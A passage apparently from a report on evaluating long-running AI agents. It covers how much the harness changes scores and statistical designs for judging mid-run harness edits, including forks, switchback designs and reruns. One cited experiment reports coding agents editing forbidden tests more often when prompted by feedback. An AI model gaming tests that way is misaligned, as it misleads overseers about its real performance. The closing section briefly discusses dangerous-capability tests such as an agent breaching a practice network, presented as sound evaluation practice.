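The columns for average scores are in squared points. A harness effect of 10 points is large enough to change most leaderboards, yet it explains less than 1% of the variance in single outcomes, so a figure of 0.3% doesn't by itself mean that the harness is unimportant.

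The two experiments still give different answers about which matters more, largely because of the choice of models. Two of the models Dan and colleagues tested solved around 96% of the tasks, leaving little room for a harness to help, and their scores varied by only 0.9 and 1.7 points across harnesses. The third, Inkling, was weaker, and its score varied by 7.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

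*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also found that models mattered more. Twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points, while GPT-5.5 spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses and Claude Opus 4.7 spanned 7.2 across three. But larger groups usually have wider ranges, and if scores are roughly bell-shaped, twelve should span about 1.4 times as much as five and 1.9 times as much as three. After this adjustment, the spread across models was about 2.4 times the spread across harnesses for GPT-5.5, but only 1.2 times for Claude. Liu and Han also point out that most of these scores came from single runs, so part of the 4.9 and 7.2 points may be noise.

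### Where the large effects come from

Other comparisons found differences within this range or well outside it. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, includes ten models that ran in the same five harnesses under two setups. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) ran every task four times, so the large differences it found are less likely to be due to chance.

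| Comparison | Models | Harnesses per model | Range of one model's scores across harnesses, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 | 3 | 0.9 to 7.5 |
| Liu and Han, 445 tasks | 4 | 3 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 2 | 3 or 5 | 4.9 and 7.2 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3 | 3 | 8.5 to 13.0 |
| *OfficePrism* | 10 | 5 | 3.5 to 15.4, median 8.6 |
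| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 6.3 to 27.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 45 coding tasks | 4 | 4 | 5.0 to 38.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for the other |

When two harnesses both work properly with a model, their scores typically seem to differ by 0 to 10 points. Much larger differences usually have a more specific cause.

**Running out of context.** Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one coding harness. The control kept the whole conversation in view and stopped when it no longer fit. The other configuration shortened old tool results, warned the model when it was repeating itself and corrected some predictable command problems. Lewis ran Qwen3.6 on the same 169 tasks with three sizes of context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once:

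| Context window, in tokens | Solved with the full conversation | Solved with the added controls |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The added controls solved 29 more tasks in the smallest window and made no real difference in the largest. Three other models also improved in the smallest window, including one that went from 22 solved tasks to 53. Lewis changed several things at once and ran each task once per configuration, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from shortening the old results. Much of it probably came from keeping the agent going, since the agent took about twice as many turns in total with the added controls.

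*MedicalHarness* tested context management more directly by switching off only the summaries. With a deliberately small context window, one model overflowed the window in 67 of 72 browser episodes, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. With the models' normal windows, the commercial harnesses summarized in only 2% to 5% of episodes, so their memory rules could have little effect on the average score.

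An adapter is the code that passes a task to the harness and collects the result. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench*, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. This 54-point difference shows how much of an agent's ability a poor adapter can hide, and describing the difference as the benefit of a better agent would be misleading.

A harness may also be built for different work than the evaluation requires. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) asks agents to write answers to engineering problems. Every model in its comparison scored lower in Aider, a code-editing harness, than in OpenCode, and the largest gap was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

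Agents often fail to submit an answer, and how often this happens can depend on the harness. On two kinds of task in *MedicalHarness*, the proportion of attempts with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points across harnesses. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A company choosing an agent should count a missing answer as a failure, but a researcher studying whether the model could have solved the problem should report missing answers separately.

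Some large differences remain hard to explain. Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode and 11.9 in Pi on ClawMark, a set of multi-day workflow tasks, even though in Pi it almost always finished normally and submitted output the scorer could read. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi often planned an action in Pi without carrying it out. But attempts with this problem scored only about 1 point lower than the others, so it can't explain most of the 58-point gap.

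Results on small benchmarks need similar care. Gertler and colleagues cite a jump from 2% to 12% on SWE-Bench Mobile, which is a sixfold increase but only 10 percentage points. On a set of 50 tasks, that would mean solving six instead of one.

Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A strong model may recover from a confusing error message that stops a weaker one. But this is only a tendency, since Claude Opus 5 dropped 27 points in Pi.

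Yao and colleagues also checked whether interactions help in choosing a harness. They picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points but raised the proportion of tasks with full marks by about 2.5 points. Many apparent best pairings may therefore be partly luck, at least when the score gives partial credit.

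### From hours to days

These experiments mostly measured short attempts. Lewis allowed eight minutes per task, Dan and colleagues 50 minutes, and *MedicalHarness* an hour. Li and colleagues' eight-hour limit on Terminal-Bench 4 comes closer to a long run but is still a small fraction of ten days.

The harness probably affects results more in longer runs. Memory rules that hardly matter in an hour will affect most of the work in a run of several days. Rare faults also have more time to occur. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 of Li and colleagues' runs the agent's final command never returned. In a ten-day run, one such command on day two could waste the remaining eight days.

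Small advantages can also accumulate. Suppose an agent must get through all 20 stages of a project. If one harness gives it a 97% chance of success at each stage and another gives it 99%, its chances of completing the project are 54% and 82%. This assumes that one failure ends the run. An agent with days to work may instead notice the failure and repair it, which would narrow the gap between the two harnesses' results.

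Li and colleagues' results are consistent with longer tasks magnifying harness effects, but don't establish it. Across the four harnesses used with all five models, four models' scores varied more on Terminal-Bench 4 than on two benchmarks with shorter limits. But Terminal-Bench 4 had fewer tasks and gave no partial credit, so its scores were noisier. If a rerun changes 15% of outcomes, chance alone would produce a range of about 7 points across four harnesses.

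A change during a run is usually much smaller than a switch to another product. In separate tests with Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its shell, and tried a version from a year earlier. Every result was within one task of the unmodified runs. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which scores did not improve significantly but token use nearly doubled. These findings are reassuring about routine updates, except for faults that take days to appear.

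For a ten-day run, it seems reasonable to assume at first that a routine update to a harness that already works well will change the score by a few points. If the update changes the memory rules, the handling of stuck commands or the way the agent submits its work, evaluators should allow for tens of points until they have better evidence.

Getting that evidence from full-length runs is expensive. The 1,800 attempts in the three-by-three experiment cost $216, while a two-by-two design with two ten-day runs per combination would cost $96,000 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. Evaluators can test memory rules more cheaply by shrinking the context window, as Lewis did, so that even a short task overflows it. But a short task won't reproduce a fault that depends on elapsed time, such as Claude Code's idle-hour bug.

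## Estimating what one change did

Other teams' experiments suggest how large a harness effect could be, but an evaluator often needs to know what one change did in one run. Suppose an agent has 240 hours to move a large program to a new database. At hour 100 it gets stuck on a failing build. At hour 130 the operator adds a debugging tool, and two hours later the build passes. The tool may have gotten the agent unstuck, but the order of events is weak evidence that it did.

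### Why the agent might have moved on anyway

Operators edit harnesses when a run is going badly, so the hours just before an edit are unusually bad. The hours after it will tend to look better even if the edit does nothing. Statisticians call this confounding, because the trouble that prompted the edit also distorts the before-and-after comparison.

Agents also free themselves by chance. Suppose a stuck agent escapes at random after 35 hours on average, and its chance of escaping in the next hour is always the same. The chance that it escapes within 3 hours of a useless edit is

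$$1 - e^{-3/35} \approx 8\%.$$

This would be fairly convincing if the operator had made only one edit. But if the operator makes twenty useless edits during the run and watches each for 3 hours, the chance that at least one seems to work is

$$1 - e^{-60/35} \approx 82\%.$$

The edit that seemed to work is also the one most likely to stay in the harness and appear in the report.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of luck in *Repair or Resample?*. They collected 536 failures from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. Rerunning each failed task up to three times, without other changes, produced a success in 6.9% of cases. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer succeeded in 4.3%, and using a separate critic succeeded in 3.7%. Without the plain reruns for comparison, both methods would have appeared to repair some failures. Some successes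 also depended on luck. When the researchers reran 54 successful attempts three times each, 39 failed at least once.

The parts of a task also differ in difficulty. After the failing build, the agent may reach a long stretch of routine edits and speed up regardless of its tools. A useful change made just before the hardest part could look harmful for the same reason.

Work that an agent did under the old harness can also distort the comparison. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work. An agent's performance on day six can therefore depend heavily on what it did under day four's harness.

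Several designs handle these problems better than a before-and-after comparison does. The costs below assume $50 per hour of running time, as in the earlier examples.

| Design | Main assumption | Extra cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued without the edit | None |
| Switching back and forth | The effects of each setting fade soon after a switch | None, if the run has time for several switches |
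| Randomized switching | Chance alone picks the setting, and evaluators know how long its effects last | None for hourly measures, but possibly thousands of runs for a final score |
| Forks from a saved state | The copies match the original in everything that matters | $12,000 for 24 copies of 10 hours |
| Full reruns | The runs differ only in the harness and chance | At least $96,000 for eight runs |

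### Interrupted time series

The design that takes the least extra work uses only the log. The evaluator fits a trend to measurements from before the edit, extends it past the edit, and checks whether the later measurements depart from it. Public health researchers use this design for changes that affect a whole population at once. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) applies it to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events. Admissions after the ban were about 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend.

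A common form of the model is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) X_t,$$

where $Y_t$ is the measurement at time $t$, $t_0$ is the time of the change, and $X_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The coefficient $\beta_1$ gives the original trend, $\beta_2$ the sudden jump at the change, and $\beta_3$ the change in slope.

The model works badly for a stuck agent. The agent's progress before the edit is flat, so the extended trend shows no progress for the rest of the run, and the estimated effect of the edit includes all the progress the agent makes afterwards. But with an average escape time of 35 hours, the agent had about a 96% chance of getting unstuck on its own in the remaining 110 hours.

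This design is more useful for quantities that the evaluator can measure many times and that respond quickly. If 20% of searches failed every hour for five days, and only 2% have failed each hour since the operator repaired the search tool, the repair is probably responsible. The evaluator should check the log for anything else that changed in the hour of the repair, such as a restart or a vendor update. A second series that the repair shouldn't affect, such as failures of the other tools, helps to rule out a general improvement in the servers.

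Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn about changes in how the data are recorded. The rule that let Claude press several buttons per step in Pokémon was one such change. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected pattern, such as a jump or a gradual change, before looking at the results. Someone who tries several patterns and keeps the one that fits best will find effects that aren't there.

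Measurements from neighboring hours also tend to be similar, so each one adds less information than an independent measurement would. If each hour's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 110 hourly measurements provide only about as much information as 37 independent ones.

### Switching back and forth

An operator can also turn a change on and off several times during one run. If search failures fall whenever the new setting is on and rise whenever it is off, coincidence is unlikely.

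Researchers who study one patient at a time call this approach a single-case design. They write A for the usual condition and B for the new one, so an ordinary harness edit is an AB sequence. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, explain that each change of phase gives one opportunity to see an effect, and that guidelines require at least three such opportunities. The shortest design that qualifies is ABAB, with at least three measurements, and ideally five, in every phase.

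One of their examples is a woman with a brain injury who alternated between two kinds of occupational therapy. Her average score on daily tasks was 30% with the standard therapy, 64% with the new one, 54% when she returned to the standard one, and 86% when the new one resumed. Her average rose both times the new therapy began, but it didn't fall back to 30% in between, perhaps because she was recovering anyway or had kept some of what she learned.

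Carryover is a problem even when it fades. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies switching in systems where the effects of earlier conditions fade at a steady rate. With standard designs, the error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the length of the experiment, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ without carryover. Halving the error therefore requires an experiment eight times as long, rather than four times. Discarding the measurements just after each switch removes most of this slowdown.

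Agents that keep notes and files don't reliably forget what happened under an earlier setting. Once the build passes, turning off the debugging tool won't make it fail again, so switching the tool on and off can't show whether it helped the agent fix the build. Switching suits settings with little lasting effect, such as the number of times the harness retries a failed page request. The operator also needs a way to switch without restarting the session, because a restart may clear the conversation. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carryover effects, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems as reasons to avoid switchback designs, and a long agent run can easily have all three.

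### Randomized switching

A regular schedule can coincide with something else that affects the results. If the operator switches every 12 hours, one setting may get all the nights, when the model's servers are less busy. Drawing the schedule at random makes this unlikely. It also lets the evaluator run a simple test by recalculating the result for every schedule the draw could have produced and checking how unusual the actual result is.

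In the therapy example, there are 455 ways to divide 24 measurements into four phases of at least three each. The actual schedule gave the largest difference of all, so if the therapists had drawn it at random, the p-value would be 1/455, or about 0.002.

A randomization test is weak when a run contains only one change. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* gives the example of 15 measurements with at least three per phase, which leaves only ten possible start times for the change. The p-value therefore can't go below 0.1, however large the effect is. According to Bouwmeester and Jongerling (2020), in *Power of a randomization test*, this kind of test on a single case has almost no chance of finding an effect unless there are more than 40 measurements and the effect exceeds 1.5 standard deviations.

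It helps to introduce the change at different times in several runs. With three runs and two possible start times reserved for each place in the order, there are 48 possible arrangements, so the smallest p-value is about 0.02. But evaluators have to draw the start times at random in advance. An operator who adds a tool because the agent is stuck has not chosen the moment at random, and running the test afterwards can't correct for that.

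If little of a setting's effect carries over after it is changed, an evaluator could divide the 240 hours into 60 four-hour blocks, randomly assign 30 to each of the setting's two values, and ignore the first hour of each block. If the blocks are otherwise independent, this would reliably detect a difference of about 0.7 times the standard deviation between blocks. The evaluator has only 60 random assignments, even if the agent makes thousands of tool calls. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its test requires the evaluator to know how long carryover lasts, which *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes finding through a series of experiments.

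The random choice can also take place at individual decisions. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, had customer-service agents propose tool calls, then flipped a virtual coin for each call. On heads, a stronger model reviewed the call and could replace it. On tails, the harness carried it out directly. This made it possible to estimate the effect of a review at a particular point, written as

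$$b(h) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid H = h],$$

where $h$ is everything recorded up to that point, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the final outcomes with and without the review. This estimate also depends on what happens later. If the coin flips continue, it gives the effect of adding one review to a run that will probably have others, which may differ from the effect of a single review.

The effects varied a lot with the situation. In simulated phone tasks, reviewing calls that construct a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points, compared with 1.8 for all time and calculation calls together. In a coding experiment, feedback encouraging the agent to edit forbidden tests increased rule violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and 9.4 after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The intervals for those two figures overlap, so the difference between them isn't certain,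 but it would be unwise to assume that an edit has the same effect on day two as on day nine.

Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 short runs for the customer-service experiment. A run has only one final outcome, however many coin flips it contains, and 2,280 ten-day runs would cost about $27 million. This design is practical for long runs only if it uses outcomes that the evaluator can measure soon after each decision.

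A modest randomized trial could separate the effect of an edit from the reason for making it. Every time an agent makes no progress for 24 hours, a program randomly either adds a debugging tool for the next 10 hours or leaves the harness unchanged. Evaluators can then compare stuck agents that got the tool with stuck agents that didn't. They would have to remove the tool after each 10-hour episode and prevent the agent from saving a copy, and they would probably need several runs to collect enough episodes.

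### Forking from a saved state

Forks give a more direct answer because every copy faces the same obstacle with the same notes and files. In the database example, an evaluator who had saved the state at hour 130, just before the edit, could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the outcome, the number of copies and the time limit.
2. Restore 24 separate copies of the saved state.
3. Randomly give 12 copies the old harness and 12 the new one.
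4. Run both groups during the same period, so that a busy server or a model update affects them equally.
5. Count the copies that get past the build within 10 hours.

Suppose the result is:

| | Escaped | Still stuck | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| New harness | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The difference is 58 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 78 using Newcombe's method, which suits small samples. The edit probably helps at this point, but by how much is very uncertain.

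Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. If the harness made no difference, the same 13 copies would have escaped anyway, and only the random assignment determined how many of them had the old harness. The probability of exactly three is

$$\frac{\binom{12}{3}\binom{12}{10}}{\binom{24}{13}} = \frac{220 \times 66}{2{,}496{,}144} \approx 0.0058.$$

Adding the probabilities of the more extreme results gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0061, and including equally extreme results in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.012. The original run shouldn't count as a thirteenth copy with the new harness, because its escape prompted the test.

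Nobody can be sure that the original agent escaped because of the tool. Three of the 12 copies escaped without it, so perhaps three of the ten that escaped with it would have escaped anyway.

The experiment also shows very little about the rest of the task. All 24 copies come from one moment in one run. In another run, the agent might never hit this build problem, or might have better notes when it does. The tool could also be useless for the next problem, or slow the agent down by filling its context with output.

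The final score may not change much either. If escape times follow the same pattern as before, and 10 of 12 runs escape within 10 hours, the average wait with the tool is about 5.6 hours, a saving of around 29 hours. The saving affects the score if the agent would otherwise have run out of time. If the remaining work takes only 20 hours, most runs would have finished under either harness.

Detecting smaller effects requires many more copies. An evaluator would need about 60 copies per harness, at a total cost of $60,000, to reliably distinguish an escape rate of 25% from one of 50%.

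### Forks in published experiments

The clearest published example of forking concerns compaction, also called compression. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 197 points where compaction had occurred in simulated app tasks. From each point, they ran nine continuations with the full conversation and nine with the summary that replaced it. They turned off all later compression to isolate the effect of that one summary.

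Most summaries did little harm. Although 151 of the 197 made the rest of the task longer, only 12 added more than five steps, and only 11 cut the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Of the 67 summaries in failed runs, 43 left the chance of success unchanged, and 27 of the 130 in successful runs reduced it. An evaluator who blamed the summaries in failed runs and trusted those in successful ones would often have been wrong. With nine continuations per group, the standard error for a single summary can be as high as 24 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one estimate.

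Shorter continuations take less compute. An earlier study, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), forked runs at 590 points but followed each copy for no more than five actions. Summaries led to about 0.11 more blocked or failed actions at the first step. Five actions are enough to find immediate confusion, but not to show whether the agent later recovers.

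The control group matters as much as the number of copies. The copies with the old harness should be restarted too, because adding a tool often involves restarting the session, which may itself free an agent that was going in circles. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, counts a step as responsible if any of several replacements leads to success. For our stuck agent, this kind of rule would far too often credit a change that had no effect. If each copy has a 25% chance of escape, at least one of three unchanged copies would escape 58% of the time.

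If the edit is a hint, a third group can receive a note of the same length with no useful information. Luo and Peng (2026) used a similar control for question answering in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*. They gave a model either a source containing the correct answer or a nearly identical source with a wrong one. The correct source raised accuracy by 19 to 26 percentage points more than the wrong one, which shows that the source's content mattered, not just its presence. But part of that gap may come from the wrong answer misleading the model, a problem that a neutral note avoids.

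Luan and colleagues found that a single repair at a suspicious step fixed 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% at a randomly chosen step. This is good evidence that the method does more than give the agent another try. But the suspicious-step repairs also included tailored instructions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from choosing the right step.

### What prevents an exact fork

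Saving and restoring an agent's machine doesn't take long. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured about a second to save the state and half a second to restore it on two existing systems. Making sure the saved state includes everything is harder.

**Incomplete snapshots.** A copy of the files omits what programs had in memory, and a copy of the memory may not match the disk. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system that shuts down idle agents and rebuilds them later, can't restore background programs, open network connections or interactive command-line sessions, so it leaves an agent running if it depends on any of these. The database agent might well have a test server running in the background, and a copy without that server would fail for a reason unrelated to either harness.

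Even a small omission from a snapshot can change the result. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes forks of a physics simulation in which some levels require objects to stay in contact for a certain time. The snapshot has to include the contact timers, because two copies with identical positions could otherwise reach different results.

**Random sampling.** Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can diverge from the first reply. Even setting the randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which 1,000 replies to one prompt at that setting included 80 different texts. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged because the server's arithmetic varied with the number of requests it was handling. Special software can prevent this, but only if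 the hardware and software versions stay the same.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found randomness outside the model. They saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued five copies of each state with a fixed script instead of a model. The copies of each state agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved it too, every copy matched the original. The final grades had matched even before this fix, so checking only the grades would have missed the problem.

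This kind of randomness is mostly harmless in an experiment with many copies, if it affects both harnesses equally. The evaluator is comparing escape rates and doesn't need every copy to repeat the original word for word. Forcing the random numbers to match can mislead the evaluator when there is only one pair. Mahale gives a four-step example in which a retrieved fact affects the outcome both directly and through a later step. In about one run in ten, the later step reverses the fact, the two effects cancel out, and changing the fact seems to do nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples a step and compares the distribution of outcomes, which suits our fork experiment better.

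A vendor's servers may hold cached conversations, uploaded files or settings that the evaluator can't save, and the vendor may have replaced the model since the original run. Running both groups, with and without the change, at the same time keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies to the current model and might not explain what happened in the original run.

**External services.** Luan and colleagues rebuilt the early part of each failed run by feeding recorded replies back to the system, and checked that every request matched the original. These early parts matched exactly, but the continuations reproduced the failure only 81% of the time, compared with 68% for complete reruns. In one case, Wikipedia's servers had answered the original request but refused the replayed one because they had received too many requests. Twenty-four copies of an agent would be even more likely to hit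 such a limit. Recorded replies avoid the problem up to the fork, but afterwards the copies may make new requests, which have no recorded replies.

Evaluators should check restored copies against the original run as well as each other, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp's copies agreed with each other but differed from the original. In the database example, the evaluator could restore 12 copies from hour 110 without changing the harness, then compare their next 10 hours with the same hours in the original log. The original's numbers of tool calls, errors and changed files should be typical of the group. One comparison is a weak test, because even if the restoration worked, the original would fall outside the range of the 12 copies on a given measure about 15% of the time. Repeating the comparison from several saved states would make a serious problem easier to notice.

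### Full reruns

The evaluator can avoid snapshots by starting every run from the beginning, randomly assigning each one to the old or new harness, and comparing the final results. This also captures effects that a fork misses because they occur before it starts. For example, a new tool may keep the agent from getting stuck at all.

However, a rerun with the debugging tool available from hour 0 doesn't measure the effect of adding it at hour 130, because the agent may never meet the build problem. To measure how much the tool helps a stuck agent, the evaluator could apply a written rule, such as adding the tool after 30 hours without progress, in half the runs. But the rule never adds the tool in runs that don't get stuck. If only half of the runs get stuck, a 40-point benefit for stuck agents shrinks to 20 points overall, and detecting it takes about four times as many runs.

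With three full runs per harness, a test that compares all possible assignments can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, even if every run with the new harness beats every run with the old one. Four per harness can give a p-value of 0.03, and those eight runs would cost $96,000. Repeating the 12-against-12 comparison with full runs would cost $288,000, or 24 times as much as the forks.

Shorter tasks make larger samples practical. Liu and Han estimate that 45 coding tasks would detect a 12-point difference between harnesses only about half the time, while 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time. Shorter tasks are a reasonable way to test a general-purpose tool, but not a tool that helps only after days of work.

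Reruns can also test the parts of a larger change. *Harness-R1* (2026) ran agents with automatically written harness edits, without them, and with one kind of edit removed at a time, using three reruns per benchmark in each case. The full set raised the average success rate by 8.9 points, to 53.1%. Removing the edits that act just before the agent's actions lowered that rate by 3.9 points, and removing those that help it recover from errors lowered it by 3.3. The effect of each kind of edit can depend on which others are present, and its importance differed between benchmarks. If an operator made twelve changes in one batch, removing them one at a time could therefore miss two that do the same job, because removing either would leave the other in place to do it.

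Forks and reruns work well together. Min and colleagues used forks to find harmful summaries and wrote five new versions of the compression instructions in response. They then tested each version on complete tasks, because new instructions change every later summary and lead the agent into situations that the original forks did not cover.

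## What a changed run can still show about the model

Forks and reruns can show what one edit did. Most people who read about a ten-day run want to know what the model can do, and a run whose harness changed along the way supports some answers much better than others. People commonly make six claims from such runs:

| Claim | What must be true | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can reach the goal with some help | The agent reached the real goal, and nobody did the hard part for it | Every intervention, and the steps that completed each stage |
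| It can do so with the final harness from the start | A fresh run with that harness, frozen, reaches the goal | The final configuration, a clean starting state, and every attempt |
| It can do so with a minimal harness | A fresh run with only the listed parts reaches the goal | Everything the model received, and evidence that nobody added to it |
| It needs a given time or cost | The figure covers one configuration and every attempt | Timestamps, tokens, prices, people's hours, and abandoned attempts |
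| It cannot do the task | Many attempts failed in several harnesses that worked properly | The cause of each failure, including crashes and exhausted budgets |
| It beats another model | Both models had the same harness, or the same rule for changing it, and the gap is larger than chance would produce | Both models' configurations, help, budgets and repeated runs |

### Reaching the goal with some help

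A claim that an agent completed a task usually still holds when the run was changed partway through, because one completion is enough to support it. Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* in its first run, even though Zhang made changes during that run.

How much a result tells us about the model depends on what help the agent received. Suppose the database agent from the last section finishes its work after the operator adds a debugging tool. The agent still had to find the fault and fix it, so the result is informative about the model. If the operator instead repaired the build by hand, the agent didn't do the hardest part of the task. A reader can't tell which of these happened if the log entry only reads "operator intervention, day 6".

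Reporting the claim by stage helps. If people stepped in during two of ten stages, the agent completed the other eight without new help, though it may still have been using tools from earlier interventions.

### Starting again with the final harness

A company that plans to deploy the final harness needs stronger evidence than a changed run provides, because it needs to know that the agent can do the whole task under that harness. Suppose the agent planned the move to the new database under harness $h_1$, copied the data under $h_2$ and ran the final tests under $h_3$. The run doesn't show how the agent would plan the move or copy the data under $h_3$. An edit that helps with testing, such as truncating long outputs, could make the agent miss half the tables during planning.

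Editing a harness can break things that used to work even when the overall score rises, so someone who checks only that score may keep a harmful edit. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite a simple harness for another model over up to 20 rounds. When Qwen3.7-Max did this for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general agent tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

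Whoever makes an edit may not foresee what it will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve a coding harness and predict the effects of its own edits. On average, the agent predicted 51% of the tasks that began to pass after an edit, but only 11% of those that began to fail. People may do better than this agent, but an operator in the middle of a long run rarely goes back to check the early stages.

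*EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark built around such checks, retests the agent on unchanged old tasks as the harness gains tools, skills and specialist agents. For a ten-day run, an evaluator could fork saved states from days 1, 4 and 7, and run each for a few hours with the final harness. This would reveal obvious damage in a fraction of the time a full run takes, though the forks from later days would start with notes written under older harnesses.

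Only a confirmatory run tests the whole claim, and one success doesn't show that the agent is reliable. If all of $n$ independent attempts succeed, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$, and if all of them fail, that it is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

| Fresh attempts | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed | Highest plausible success rate if all fail |
|---|---|---|
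| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |

### The stretch before the first change

If a run began with a minimal harness, only the segment before the first change directly tests the model in that harness. Later segments can provide a little evidence when the log shows that the agent didn't use an addition. For example, Gemini solved two boulder puzzles before Zhang added a helper for them.

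The segment before the first change is the least contaminated part of any changed run, because no earlier configuration has left notes or files behind. It shows what the agent finished with the original harness, and evaluators can compare it with another model's work in the same harness over the same hours.

A changed run doesn't show what would have happened without the change. In the database example, the operator stepped in at hour 130, when the agent had been stuck for 30 hours. We know that the agent would have needed more than 30 hours to get past the build with the first harness, but not how many more.

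Averages over this segment can mislead too, since operators tend to step in when things are going badly. Suppose the agent moved 60 tables by hour 100 and none after that. It averaged 0.60 tables per hour until it got stuck, but only 0.46 over the whole segment. Evaluators who want to compare two models should choose a time in advance, such as hour 72, and leave both harnesses alone until then.

"Minimal" also needs a definition. Anthropic describes a harness that gave Fable 5 only raw screenshots of *Pokémon FireRed*. The minimal harness in the *Pokémon Emerald* experiments below also supplies a text map that software builds from the game's memory. A model that can barely read the screen could do well with the *Emerald* harness and fail completely with the *FireRed* one.

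### Claims about cost and failure

The 813 hours of Gemini's first run measure how long that project took, not how long the model needs. The harness can also affect token use much more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses and two models on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A harness change on day five could therefore make the earlier token counts useless even if it had no visible effect on the outcome.

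Evaluators also have to decide whether to count the cost of building the harness. In *Evo-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best harness, but its rewriting alone cost more than $500. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent less than a dollar on rewriting and achieved a little over half the improvement. A company that will use the harness thousands of times can ignore the $500, but the cost of a single success should include it.

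Failures are harder to interpret than successes. An agent's failure is better evidence of inability if experts kept improving its harness than if the harness was bare. But the experts' edits may have caused the failure, and the agent might have succeeded with a different harness.

*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) gives some evidence that failures can depend on the harness. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models run only part of the model for each token.) The researchers ran four small open models in five harnesses on 413 software issues. In every harness, models solved some issues that no model solved in the other four. Some of these successes were probably luck, since Liu and Han found that swapping the harness changes about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Even so, "the model failed ten times in each of these three harnesses, with 240 hours per attempt"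 is a much safer claim than "the model can't do it".

### When it is enough to show that something is reachable

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often need to know only whether the model can reach the goal with help. Suppose an agent tries to break into a practice network and fails for four days. The operator then adds a standard network scanner, and the agent gets in on day six. This run shows that the model can break in with the help of a common tool, which an attacker could also add. It can't show how the model would have done with the scanner from the start.

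The evaluators should still ask whether an attacker could get the same help. Anyone can download a scanner, but a hint from the network's designer is much harder to get, so a success that depended on one is weak evidence about real attacks.

The wording of the developer's threshold also matters. One genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* do something, but not how often it succeeds or how much it helps a beginner. A beginner lacks the kind of help that an expert operator's edits provide.

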